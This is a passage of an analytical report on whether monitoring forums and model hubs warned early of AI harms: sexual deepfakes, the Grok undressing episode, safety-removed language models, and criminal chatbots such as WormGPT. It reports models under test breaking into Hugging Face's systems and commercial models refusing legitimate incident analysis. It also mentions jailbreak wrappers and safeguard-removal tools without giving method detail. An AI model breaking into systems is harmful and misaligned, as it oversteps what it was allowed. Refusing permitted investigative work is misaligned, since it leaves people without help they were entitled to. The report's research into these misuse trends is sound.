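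Of the models Wang and colleagues found, only 935 openly offered the likeness of a real person. The 97% drop from 34,439 in 2024 is not a reliable measure of the ban's effect, because a keyword search cannot find a file called "Test model". Still, the roughly 5,000 copies on Hugging Face were about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted. Others may have survived elsewhere, but a casual user could no longer find a model by typing in a person's name.

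Some of the activity may have moved to 4chan. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running 4chan thread devoted to sexual deepfakes and found more talk of models and other resources in July and August 2025. They suggest displacement from Civitai as a possible cause. Their data begin in June, a month after the ban, so they don't cover how common such talk was before it.

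### Private people were missing from the counts

Most of the sexual deepfakes that Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified on a 4chan board showed people who were not celebrities, whereas the hub studies had suggested that victims were mostly famous. Their paper, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, covers a board where people post photographs and ask others to make sexual images from them. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 3,661 threads and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, about a third of them videos. Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the deepfakes, although the researchers defined celebrities broadly, as anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. They used an AI classifier to decide who was a celebrity, and it was right on 88 of 100 test images.

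Cui and colleagues give three reasons why earlier work missed these victims. A famous actress may appear in hundreds of items, while items showing private people are spread thinly across thousands of targets. Pictures of private people seldom leave the thread where they first appear, and their cases rarely make the news. Hubs also show little of this for a technical reason. Training a model of one person used to take about 20 good photographs, which are easy to find for an actress, and other fans would want the finished file. Newer methods need only one picture and no special model of the person, so nobody uploads a file to a hub that would identify the target.

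Cui and colleagues interpret their result as a shift from celebrities to ordinary people, and contrast it with a figure of 4.7% non-celebrities in earlier studies. Part of the difference must come from the choice of site, because MrDeepFakes nominally prohibited private targets, whereas the 4chan board had no such rule and existed to take requests. A proper test would measure the same board over several years.

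Other evidence suggests the number of private victims was growing. Kamachee and colleagues cite the monitoring company ActiveFence, which reported a 400% rise between 2022 and 2023 in threads about making such images of private individuals. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of pupils making sexual images of classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023. Forum monitors and schools had therefore warned about private victims two years before researchers published their counts of celebrity models, while anyone relying on hubs alone would have focused on celebrities.

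### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI offers on the social network X, began using its image-editing feature on a large scale to undress people in photographs. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour, while Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The second estimate averages about 11,400 an hour, well above the peak in the first, so the two must rest on different definitions or methods. Either rate would far exceed that of MrDeepFakes, which accumulated 42,986 videos in five years, although a still image takes far less work than a video did then.

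Model hubs could not have given warning of this. Grok is a closed model that runs on xAI's computers, so it has no page on Hugging Face or Civitai and no downloads to count. Users also did not need to fine-tune anything.

The forums did contain some signs. In the thread Medeiros and colleagues studied between June and November 2025, Grok accounted for 12.9% of all mentions of AI models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. In October one user asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests, and another replied that it had not and that Grok could still make deepfakes of celebrities. Mentions are crude evidence, because the researchers found them by keyword and some may have been complaints that Grok had refused requests. Even so, a large company's chatbot should not have been so prominent in a thread of that kind.

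A second set of forum data, by contrast, made Grok look relatively harmless a few weeks before the scandal. In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues counted search results on six subreddits for Grok's video generator, which xAI had deliberately allowed to produce sexual content. It accounted for 12.7% of the results on three subreddits devoted to sexual AI content. They divided this by Grok's share on three general subreddits, which must have been about 22%, and got a ratio of 0.58. One open-weight video model had a ratio of 1.39.

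The ratio shows how far a tool specialises in sexual content, which is useful for comparing open-weight models but is a poor measure of total harm. A product with millions of ordinary users can have a low ratio and still produce more abuse than any specialist tool. The plain share of 12.7% was more worrying than the ratio. The scan also covered Grok's videos, whereas the later abuse used its photo editing.

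Together, these posts would have justified raising an alert in the autumn of 2025 and asking xAI how Grok handled photographs of real people, but apparently nobody raised one. The posts could not have shown that millions of images would follow within weeks, because that depended on xAI offering the feature to the general public on a social network. The two analyses also reached readers too late. Medeiros and colleagues published in 2026, and Kamachee and colleagues mention the misuse of photo editing only in a note on what happened after their scan.

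### Seven years from the first report to a federal law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. It also required websites that host users' content to give victims a process for having such images removed, starting a year later. MrDeepFakes closed on 4 May 2025, the same month as the law and Civitai's ban. The table counts months from Cole's article, the latest reasonable date for an alert.

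| Date | Event | Months since December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Reddit bans r/deepfakes | 2 |
| Early 2021 | Searches, uploads and paid requests begin to climb | about 37 |
| November 2022 | Civitai opens, with its first "Celebrity" model | 59 |
| November 2023 | MrDeepFakes has passed 1.5 billion views | 71 |
| May 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act; MrDeepFakes closes; Civitai bans models of real people | 89 |
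| May 2026 | Websites' duty to remove images takes effect | 101 |

If widespread harm began in early 2021, there were about 37 months to prepare for it. Reddit acted within two months, but Congress took 89 to pass a federal law, which was 52 months too late. If widespread harm began in November 2023 instead, the law was still 18 months late. Detection was not the problem, because finding r/deepfakes a month or two earlier would not have closed either gap.

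This may be unfair to the people who had to decide in 2018. They knew of one banned subreddit and a successor site that few people used. Many unpleasant internet fads die out, so a legislator who called for a new federal criminal law on that evidence would have been relying on a forecast. Singling out this forecast because it came true would ignore the ones that didn't.

The objection is good for about the first three years but weaker after that. The company Deeptrace had already reported in 2019 that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic, as Wagner and Cetinic note. From 2021, anyone could see the growth on MrDeepFakes from its public view counts. The federal law came more than four years later. The harm to an individual woman also does not depend on how many others are targeted, and Reddit acted without knowing the total.

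Some state legislatures acted before Congress. Virginia and California passed laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019, and other states followed. But protection varied from state to state, and the people involved were hard to reach. On the 4chan thread, more than 95% of posts were anonymous, and users said they lived in the United States, Britain and elsewhere.

Regular measurement was missing for much of this period. Han and colleagues used pages that had been public all along, and a small team could have repeated the count every year from 2018. Annual counts would have shown legislators the turn in 2021 soon after it happened. Legislators probably would not have acted faster, though, given that Civitai had much better data about its own site and acted only when its payment processors objected.

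Regular counts can also show whether a response is working. Medeiros and colleagues tracked mentions on six subreddits of commercial "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. The most advertised app had given users credits for recruiting others. In October 2025 it changed its terms so that it could cancel those credits at will, and advertising for it soon dwindled. Most of the remaining posts were complaints from users about lost credits. Some people moved to other apps, but the episode suggests much of the promotion depended on a small reward that a company could withdraw.

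The federal law applies to people who publish sexual deepfakes and to the websites that host them. Medeiros and colleagues point out that it does not cover people in these communities who request images, teach others to make them or build the tools. A monitor who finds a new model of a private person on a hub can report it to the hub, but under this law the uploader has committed no crime until somebody publishes a picture made with it.

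## Language models with their safety training removed

Developers usually train language models to refuse some requests, such as writing a phishing email or explaining how to make a bomb. A safety-removed model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses, and its makers usually call it "uncensored". Hugging Face hosts thousands of these models. Researchers and security companies have been counting them, partly in the hope of getting early warning of misuse. These counts are harder to interpret than the number of image models on Civitai that were each trained on one woman's face. That number was at least a rough guide to the harm, because such models have few innocent uses.

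### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a download link on 4chan. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that copies soon spread through file-sharing networks. One person asked Meta to add the unofficial link to its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

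Journalists covered the leak within days, so anyone watching 4chan would have gained very little time. The leak's consequences were less obvious. Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who told people to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Ladish was predicting that the release would lead to crime, but he gave no date or quantity, so it is hard to say whether the prediction came true.

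LLaMA was a base model, which continues a text and has not learned to act as an assistant, so it had no refusals to remove. Hobbyists and academics turned it into chatbots by training it on ChatGPT's answers, and the chatbots learned ChatGPT's refusals too. That spring, other hobbyists released versions that did not refuse. One of the best known was WizardLM-Uncensored, whose 13-billion-parameter version was still among the ten most-liked models of this kind in 2025. The leak soon mattered much less, because in July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

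### Two ways of counting

That ranking comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime and models with their safety training removed. Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 language models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". They then trained a classifier to identify the ones without safeguards from their descriptions, parent models and training data. Knowing the parent model helps when an uploader says little, because a model whose parent has no safeguards probably has none either.

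The classifier labelled 11,598 of the models as lacking safeguards. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The classifier was right 99% of the time on models whose status the researchers already knew, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. These were fairly easy cases, since the researchers had chosen models with informative descriptions. But they also put harmful requests to 84 of the flagged models, which answered 69% of the time, compared with 23% for a group of 22 ordinary models.

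Lin and colleagues' definition is a bigger problem than their classifier because it includes models that never had any safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B, an ordinary base model from a French company. The top ten also include GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models, which EleutherAI released in 2021, before developers commonly trained models to refuse. The top ten account for about 47% of all downloads on the list, and none has "uncensored" in its name. Compressed copies of other models make up three-quarters of the 11,598 models listed.

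Lin and colleagues date the first 36 models to 2 March 2022, but Hugging Face uses that date as a placeholder for older uploads, so even the start of the series is misleading.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a September report from an AI security company, separates new models from copies. The company searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese for pages published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and reviewed everything posted by 15 prolific uploaders. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as false hits. Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were original models with their safety training removed, 8,164 were compressed copies, 547 were blends of several models, and 178 were datasets.

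Compression stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on a laptop. Other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, so deleting an original does little to make the model unavailable. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face with its 936 copies, but according to 10a Labs, other copies of those models still exist elsewhere.

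This concentration means a monitor could follow half the repackaging by watching three accounts. 10a Labs names them, a practice with ethical problems of its own. But the concentration also makes the total number of uploads an unreliable measure of what people want to do with the models. The busiest account runs a partly automated service that takes requests from the public, and it produced 2,905 copies. If its owners bought a faster computer or took a month off, the total would jump or fall even if people's aims stayed the same.

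Originals are a better measure of new activity, and their number surged after a programmer released a free tool in November 2025 that automates the removal of safeguards. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. More than half of the November models were made with the tool. The number of accounts that had ever published an original grew from about 640 to 1,055.

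The tool may not explain the whole increase. It accounted for slightly more than half of new originals after its release, but about 150 a month were made by other methods, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of that growth probably began before the release, since an average over 22 months hides any rise towards the end.

### Applications grew before uploads surged

Because an upload does not show that anyone uses a model, 10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications built on models with their safety training removed. It found 1,643 that used such a model, recommended one or had one as the default setting. Programmers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared.

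Uploads jumped after use did, so they were not a good leading indicator here. An analyst who waited for the surge in originals would have raised an alert in November or December 2025, when the monthly number of new applications had already risen about fivefold.

10a Labs attributes the growth to easier installation. Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs a language model with a single command, was becoming more polished at about the time the number of applications began to grow quickly. Instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% tell users to download a model directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of safety-removed models, which is available in Ollama's catalogue. Most of the thousands of other models on Hugging Face seem to have made little difference to programmers.

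Uploads were rising well before applications accelerated, but this is weak evidence that they gave early warning, because a count that rises for two years will precede almost any later event. The count by Lin and colleagues had been climbing since 2023. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tracked 8,608 model pages on Hugging Face and found the strongest growth in the second half of 2024, perhaps nine months before applications accelerated. Sokhansanj also found that uploads tended to jump after companies released new base models, which gave hobbyists something new to modify. By August 2025 there were fewer notable releases and the growth in uploads was slowing. Applications began to multiply that same summer, so an analyst relying on uploads would have been reassured at the wrong time.

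The choice of data series also affects the apparent trend. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, a July 2026 post from a cybersecurity company, counts only models that their uploaders openly label as free of guardrails. It gives 75 new models for July 2025, four months after Lin and colleagues counted 872 in a month. An analyst who switched from one source to the other would see a drop of more than 90%, most of which must come from the difference in definitions.

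| Source | What it counts | Earlier monthly figure | Later monthly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | All models without safeguards, including copies | 42 (April 2023) | 872 (March 2025) |
| 10a Labs | Original safety-removed models | 89 (average to October 2025) | 338 (average from November 2025) |
| ThreatDown | Models labelled as free of guardrails | 75 (July 2025) | 822 (April 2026) |
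| 10a Labs | Applications on GitHub | 30 (mid-2024) | 140–188 (late 2025) |

10a Labs' finding is stronger on the order of events than on the explanation, which rests on timing and on what the applications' instructions mention. AI coding tools were also making it much easier to write small programs in 2025, so applications that use ordinary models may have multiplied just as fast, but 10a Labs did not count those. People also delete abandoned projects, so a search in 2026 would miss more of the applications from 2024 than of the recent ones and exaggerate the growth.

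Applications on GitHub are only indirect evidence of actual use. Most attract little interest, with an average of about seven stars each (a star is GitHub's equivalent of a like). *Silent Brothers* provides more direct evidence. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to find computers whose owners had left Ollama open to the public internet. Over 293 days they found 175,108, of which at least 201, or about one in 900, ran standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the researchers could read only some of the instructions. Telling a model to ignore its safeguards is also different from removing them, and the scan would miss careful criminals, who would not leave their computers open to strangers.

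### Are the applications malicious?

10a Labs' classifier labelled 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous. It labelled none as harmless, although 16% of the applications process documents and 37% are general chatbots. 10a Labs reasons that a programmer who picks a model without safeguards has done so deliberately. That is fair, but the programmer may only want to avoid refusals of harmless requests, such as summarising a crime report. The malicious category is also broad. Besides hacking, fraud and malware, it covers any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include lawful erotic fiction.

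Lin and colleagues had found far less to worry about on GitHub. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 projects and identified 229 applications that used models without safeguards. They thought most had benign purposes and classed only 14 (6%) as malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling, mostly erotic, whereas 10a Labs later found nine applications devoted to generating malware. The mix may therefore have worsened between mid-2025 and March 2026, but different definitions and judges could easily produce the gap between 6% and 25% by themselves.

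No human checked the classifications in the 10a Labs report, and the company says it did not measure precision or recall. The GitHub search began with 44,705 candidates. If the classifier wrongly accepted just 1% of the roughly 43,000 projects that did not belong, about 430 of the 1,643 applications would be mistakes. The search probably also missed some applications. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off some of the results for Chinese and Japanese terms, and a project that never names its model would not turn up.

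Keyword counts without a second check are probably worse. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which an uploader could use for an ordinary model. But the 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified ones. So the label is a reasonable guide to what a typical model will do, though not to why somebody wanted it.

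People can have respectable reasons for wanting a model with its safety training removed. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, the head of the AI security company Alice mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, suggests that police could use such models to simulate attacks. The developer of the automated tool objects on principle to a few large companies deciding what an AI model may say.

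An incident in July 2026 is limited evidence of demand for models with their safety training removed. AI models that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. The commercial models refused because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff then did the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. GLM-5.2 still has its safety training, so the staff needed a model that refused less, but not one that never refused.

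### Downloads and sales pitches

Large download figures can make the market for these models look bigger than it is. ThreatDown (2026) reported in a press release that people had downloaded 6,644 guardrail-free models more than 22 million times in 30 days. Sokhansanj's 8,608 pages had collected 43.1 million downloads in total by September 2025, while a single popular model from Alibaba had 38.4 million.

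As on Civitai, downloads are not a count of people. A program that starts on a fresh cloud computer may download the same model again every time. The figures also exclude copies that people get through Ollama, and Lin and colleagues found a third of their 11,598 models on at least one of five other hubs.

Forecasts based on downloads can go badly wrong. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data from early 2025 to predict that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that had just become famous, would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. That is about 34 times the total Sokhansanj later found for Alibaba's popular model. Analysts have to distinguish a burst of curiosity after a release from the start of lasting growth while downloads are still rising, when the two look much the same.

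ThreatDown, which sells protection against cyberattacks, warns in a press release that organisations have "roughly six months" before criminals can easily get the next generation of AI attacks. Counts of uploads and downloads cannot support such a precise deadline, and the company has a commercial interest in setting one. The counts themselves still deserve attention, because anyone can repeat a search of Hugging Face. ThreatDown also reports that criminals increasingly rent access to mainstream commercial models, which goes against its headline numbers. It would have had little reason to publish that finding if it wanted only to frighten customers about downloads of models without guardrails.

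### Evidence of crimes

Several other observers agree that criminals mostly use commercial models instead. Trend Micro, another security company, finds in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that they still rely on jailbreaking these models. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* calls the criminal market "a parasite on the legitimate AI industry". One likely reason is that open-weight models have been some months behind the best commercial ones, so a fraudster who can get good work out of a commercial chatbot has little need to set up a weaker model at home.

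Some users of cybercrime forums are interested in models with their safety training removed. Lin and colleagues searched three forums and found that 32 of 16,106 listings concerned models on their list. Twenty of these advertised applications, including WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals whose seller said it ran on GPT-J. GPT-J never had safety training, so if the seller was telling the truth, a monitor counting models with their safety training removed would have missed the best-known criminal chatbot of 2023. In the other 12 listings, experienced users recommended models or explained how to run them. The listings show intent and some skill, but the study does not connect any of them to a victim.

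The NPR story has two more examples. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the automated tool to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls, according to Alice. The story does not report that a crime followed in either case.

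The strongest link to harm in these sources involves sexual content. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, had more than 14,000 active users on its Discord server. Lin and colleagues read the users' discussions and found that two of the service's models were safety-removed models under new names. Journalists had earlier reported, from hacked data, that some users' prompts described child sexual abuse. Such written material is illegal in some countries. The reporting did not establish which model had answered the prompts, and Muah.AI also offered commercial models to customers who paid more.

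The evidence is much better for images than for text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) state in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Investigators can find an illegal image and sometimes work out how somebody made it. A phishing email written by a model seldom carries any trace of that model, and a fraudster could have written the same email unaided.

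American politicians have begun to treat safety-removed language models as a security problem. In April 2026, researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the Department of Homeland Security, demonstrated such models to members of Congress in a closed session. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), NCITE had found that extremists were "increasingly turning to" them. NCITE gave a second demonstration in September (NCITE, 2026). These demonstrations can show that a model will answer a terrorist's question, but not how many terrorists have asked one.

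If the April demonstration counts as recognition, it came three years after the first popular safety-removed models, though Lin and colleagues had published their study eight months earlier. The usable lead time cannot be calculated because nobody has shown whether or when widespread harm began. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because these models run offline and no company keeps a record of what people ask them. Investigators would normally have to find the model on a suspect's computer, usually after the crime had taken place.

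## Malicious chatbots advertised on cybercrime forums

Malicious chatbots are chatbot services that sellers advertise to criminals. The two best known, WormGPT and FraudGPT, went on sale in the summer of 2023, and security companies and newspapers soon warned about both. Readers of the right forum could have known about WormGPT about four months before the press did. But the products mattered much less than the warnings implied, so they are a useful test of how often forum evidence raises false alarms.

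### Two products and a summer of headlines

*Hype vs. Reality*, an August 2023 study by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, reports that WormGPT's maker announced the project on HackForums in March 2023 and began selling it in June. WormGPT cost €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000. The seller promised privacy, fast replies and no refusals.

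WormGPT drew wider attention on 13 July, when SlashNext, an email security company, published a test of it. A former criminal hacker working with the company had asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a reprint of the SlashNext post, describes only this email and does not compare it with one written by ChatGPT or a human fraudster. It ends with an offer to demonstrate SlashNext's product.

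Some journalists went further than SlashNext had. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) reported the same day that hackers were already using the tool and that it significantly increased their success rate, though SlashNext's test had shown neither. That article and SC Media's *Crimeware tool WormGPT* both wrongly dated WormGPT to 2021, the year its supposed underlying model, GPT-J, was released. Dark Reading's headline, *WormGPT Cybercrime Tool Heralds an Era of AI Malware vs. AI Defenses*, was typical of the tone. The security company SOCRadar counted more than a hundred outlets that covered the story.

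Figures for WormGPT's popularity varied widely. Dissent (2023), in *WormGPT*, relayed a report that the tool's Telegram channel had gained 5,000 subscribers in a week, but joining a channel is free, and some subscribers were presumably reporters and security analysts. In August the maker told Krebs on Security (2023), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, that about 200 customers had paid.

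FraudGPT appeared on Telegram on 22 July, priced at $200 a month or $1,700 a year. The security company Netenrich reported it within days, relying on the seller's promotional material, and outlets such as The Hacker News (2023) repeated the details. Tech Newsday's *FraudGPT tool launches on dark web* (2023) added that FraudGPT had more than 3,000 confirmed sales. Even at $200 each, those sales would have brought in at least $600,000 in ten days. The seller may have been counting customers for earlier products, or may have invented the number. Netenrich also gave WormGPT's launch date as 13 July, which was the date of SlashNext's report, an easy mistake for someone following the coverage instead of the forum.

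### What the products turned out to be

WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, about two months after it went on sale, and its maker blamed the publicity. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* reports that in his farewell post he called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak. Some forum members said that WormGPT had been a scam. Sancho and Ciancaglini, however, thought it was probably the only real custom model on HackForums.

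Sancho and Ciancaglini could find no proof that FraudGPT worked, only advertisements and demonstration videos. The same Telegram channel was also selling DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, and by the end of August all four offers had disappeared. Building even one customised model takes a team months, so one seller is unlikely to have had four. Sancho and Ciancaglini suspected that the products were wrappers, programs that pass a customer's question to a mainstream chatbot with a jailbreak attached. In May 2024, Trend Micro still knew of only one real criminal model, and SecurityWeek (2024) described FraudGPT and similar services as "high on claims but low on proof".

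Other products had similar problems.

| Product | What the seller offered | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT (July 2023) | Customised bots without censorship for $90 a month | Sophos saw a user complain that the demo still refused requests |
| WolfGPT (July 2023) | A tool better than both WormGPT and ChatGPT | Sancho and Ciancaglini found one screenshot and a small program, possibly unrelated, that calls ChatGPT |
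| Evil-GPT (August 2023) | A substitute for WormGPT for $10 | A forum member who tried it said that it needed a key to OpenAI's own service |
| Xanthorox (2025) | An uncensored model on the seller's own computers for $300 a month | Trend Micro concluded that it was probably using a Google model |

Sancho and Ciancaglini looked at eight named products from 2023. If each had set off an alert that criminals had built their own AI model, at most one of the eight alerts would have been correct. Alerts that somebody was selling help with phishing would have been correct more often, because a wrapper around an existing model can also write phishing emails. Sancho and Ciancaglini point out that Evil-GPT might have been a bargain at $10 if it came with an anonymous account and working jailbreaks. But if an alert counts as correct only when someone has traced an attack to the product, none of the eight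 is known to qualify. Sophos could not establish whether WormGPT had contributed to any real attack.

Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* (2024) found shops selling three versions of WormGPT under that name less than a year after the original closed. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026), by Rapid7, another security company, describes the current versions as mostly wrappers around commercial models, and many rival services as short-lived or deceptive. Rapid7 still considers the demand real and calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy. It gives no user figures, however, and its description of FraudGPT is hard to reconcile with the fact that Trend Micro could not find a working copy.

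### What forum members wanted, doubted and feared

Dupont and colleagues studied what criminals themselves thought of AI. They queried Flare's search tool, which is built on a language model, about how forum members discussed AI and its malicious uses. The search returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and the researchers kept 163 of them, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums.

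That is only 1.3% of the results, but not all of the rest were false hits. Dupont and colleagues left out threads about AI pornography, which they considered peripheral to their question. They also left out long lists of free tools and threads about automated cryptocurrency trading, which looked to them like scammers trying to cheat other criminals. Someone monitoring forums for sexual deepfakes would have wanted to keep the AI pornography threads.

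Forum members most wanted mainstream models that would not refuse them. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about legal products, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. Open-weight models appealed to members who wanted privacy and fewer restrictions, though others complained that models run at home were slower and weaker. Some members sold stolen accounts. More ambitious members discussed using AI to rehearse scam calls, staff fraudulent call centres with synthetic voices, or negotiate with ransomware victims.

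Forum members were less enthusiastic about malicious chatbots. The threads mentioned 27 such products, but 21 of them came up only once or twice. WormGPT, which had closed well over a year earlier, was still the most discussed and came up in 13 threads. Experienced members warned newcomers that many of these products were scams or marketing stunts. They also doubted that AI could write good malicious code.

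Many forum members assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic read users' prompts and helped the police. They feared that a criminal service might be no safer, since its owner could be an undercover officer or could steal whatever the customer had stolen. Members also complained about chatbot-written posts filling the forums, and some programmers worried about losing work.

Dupont and colleagues conclude that in early 2025 criminal use of AI was still mostly limited to experiments by a small group of "innovators", Rogers's term for the first people to adopt a new technology. By the researchers' rough rating, though, nearly a third of the threads showed a high level of expertise. Exploit.in, one of the more exclusive forums, opened a section on AI in March 2025.

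One proposal is for police to flood cybercrime markets with bogus products and plant stories about criminals whom AI got into trouble. This might well put buyers off, but it could also make the forums less useful for early warning, because readers would have trouble telling which doubts about AI were real and which the police had invented.

### Three years of threads in the CrimeBB archive

A second study, from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, covers a longer period and a broader sample. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, March 2026, revised August) uses CrimeBB, the centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. A keyword search found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI or related terms and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

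The researchers used software to group the threads by topic and count them by month. They also analysed 3,203 threads by hand: 300 chosen at random, 300 chosen to cover the range of topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as relevant to AI-assisted programming. One researcher then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

About 80% of the threads the language model selected were relevant, but as a group they gave what Hughes and colleagues call a "wholly misleading" picture. They were long, interesting discussions of programming, because that was what the researchers had asked for. The random threads contained other, far more common uses of AI that the model had missed entirely. Anyone who monitors forums with a language model risks a similar bias, and Dupont and colleagues' sample may have one, since it all came from one question to such a tool.

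No AI topic exceeded 100 threads in a month, and WormGPT never reached 25. The true numbers are probably higher, since the software failed to assign a topic to 44% of the threads in a set of AI boards. Even so, this is little discussion for something that more than a hundred news outlets had covered. Most threads about malicious chatbots consisted of requests for free access, speculation, and excitement that a chatbot would discuss crime at all. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of anyone using one successfully, and interest fell from early 2024. They also cite a 2023 study which found that 212 malicious services ran on only eight underlying ones, so counting brand names would have exaggerated the market many times over.

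AI helped people who could already program, mostly with ordinary tasks such as finding errors, and often in their legitimate jobs. Beginners could not tell when AI-written code was wrong, and were better off with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone finding a new software vulnerability with AI.

Some people made money, though usually not much, by using AI to fill spam websites, write e-books, run social media bots and talk to the targets of romance scams. A typical scheme might earn a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work. AI also hurt some of these businesses. Google's AI summaries reduced traffic to spam websites, and some romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead.

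Somebody had to read the posts to tell which uses were succeeding, because the number of threads can fall after either success or disappointment. Threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the methods worked and people no longer needed advice. Posts about programming on the ChatGPT subreddit may have become rarer for the same reason. Threads about malicious chatbots also declined, but apparently because buyers were disappointed.

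### Attacks that the forums did not announce

AI companies have different evidence about crime because they can see what people ask their models to do. According to Trend Micro's summary, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group suspected of links to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against government bodies and critical infrastructure. Claude helped with reconnaissance, deceptive emails and malicious scripts. Dupont and colleagues note that Claude's false statements made the attack less effective. Hughes and colleagues add that Claude mostly coordinated existing open-source tools, and that critics doubted the gain in efficiency.

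Someone who relied on forums would not have anticipated this. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion there of using AI agents to run the logistics of cybercrime, even though their data run to a month after Anthropic's report.

Investigators have also found malicious programs that use an AI model to generate new code while running. Google described two in November 2025, including one that it had first detected in June and that still looked unfinished. Ukraine's computer emergency team found another in July 2025 in an attack on state agencies, and linked it with moderate confidence to a group associated with the Russian army. A fourth, which SentinelLABS found in September 2025, used an OpenAI service that had been obsolete since November 2023, so the program was probably nearly two years old. In Trend Micro's account, none of these discoveries began with a forum post.

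Evidence from outside the forums can cause false alarms too. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used an AI model to write its own code. Two days later, researchers at New York University published a paper about the same program, which they had built as a demonstration.

In at least one case, forum members learned of an attack only after it was in the news. Sophos' 2026 report *AI in the underground* describes how a forum's administrator posted about someone who had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks, and members then discussed the story.

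Forums may have given earlier warning of AI-assisted fraud. In April 2023 the developer of GoMailPro, a program criminals use to send spam, announced on its sales thread that it could now draft messages with ChatGPT. Almost three years later, the cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis reported that AI tools made online scams larger and more profitable, a finding that Dupont and colleagues cite but consider preliminary. The announcement came before that report, but it does not show that forum users discussed AI-assisted fraud before it began, because scammers could have been pasting text from ChatGPT since its release.

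The 2026 essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* explains that company reports have gaps as well. A company's logs do not include attacks that use open-weight models, and a careful attacker can divide the work among several companies so that none sees the whole plan. The companies also choose what to publish. Their reports are not entirely independent of forum evidence, since Google's investigators watch underground markets too.

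### Exaggeration and silence

Forums may make AI crime look worse than it is, especially when security companies repeat sellers' exaggerations to attract customers. Dupont and colleagues cite another example of alarmism, a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that claimed AI was involved in 80% of ransomware. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked the claim.

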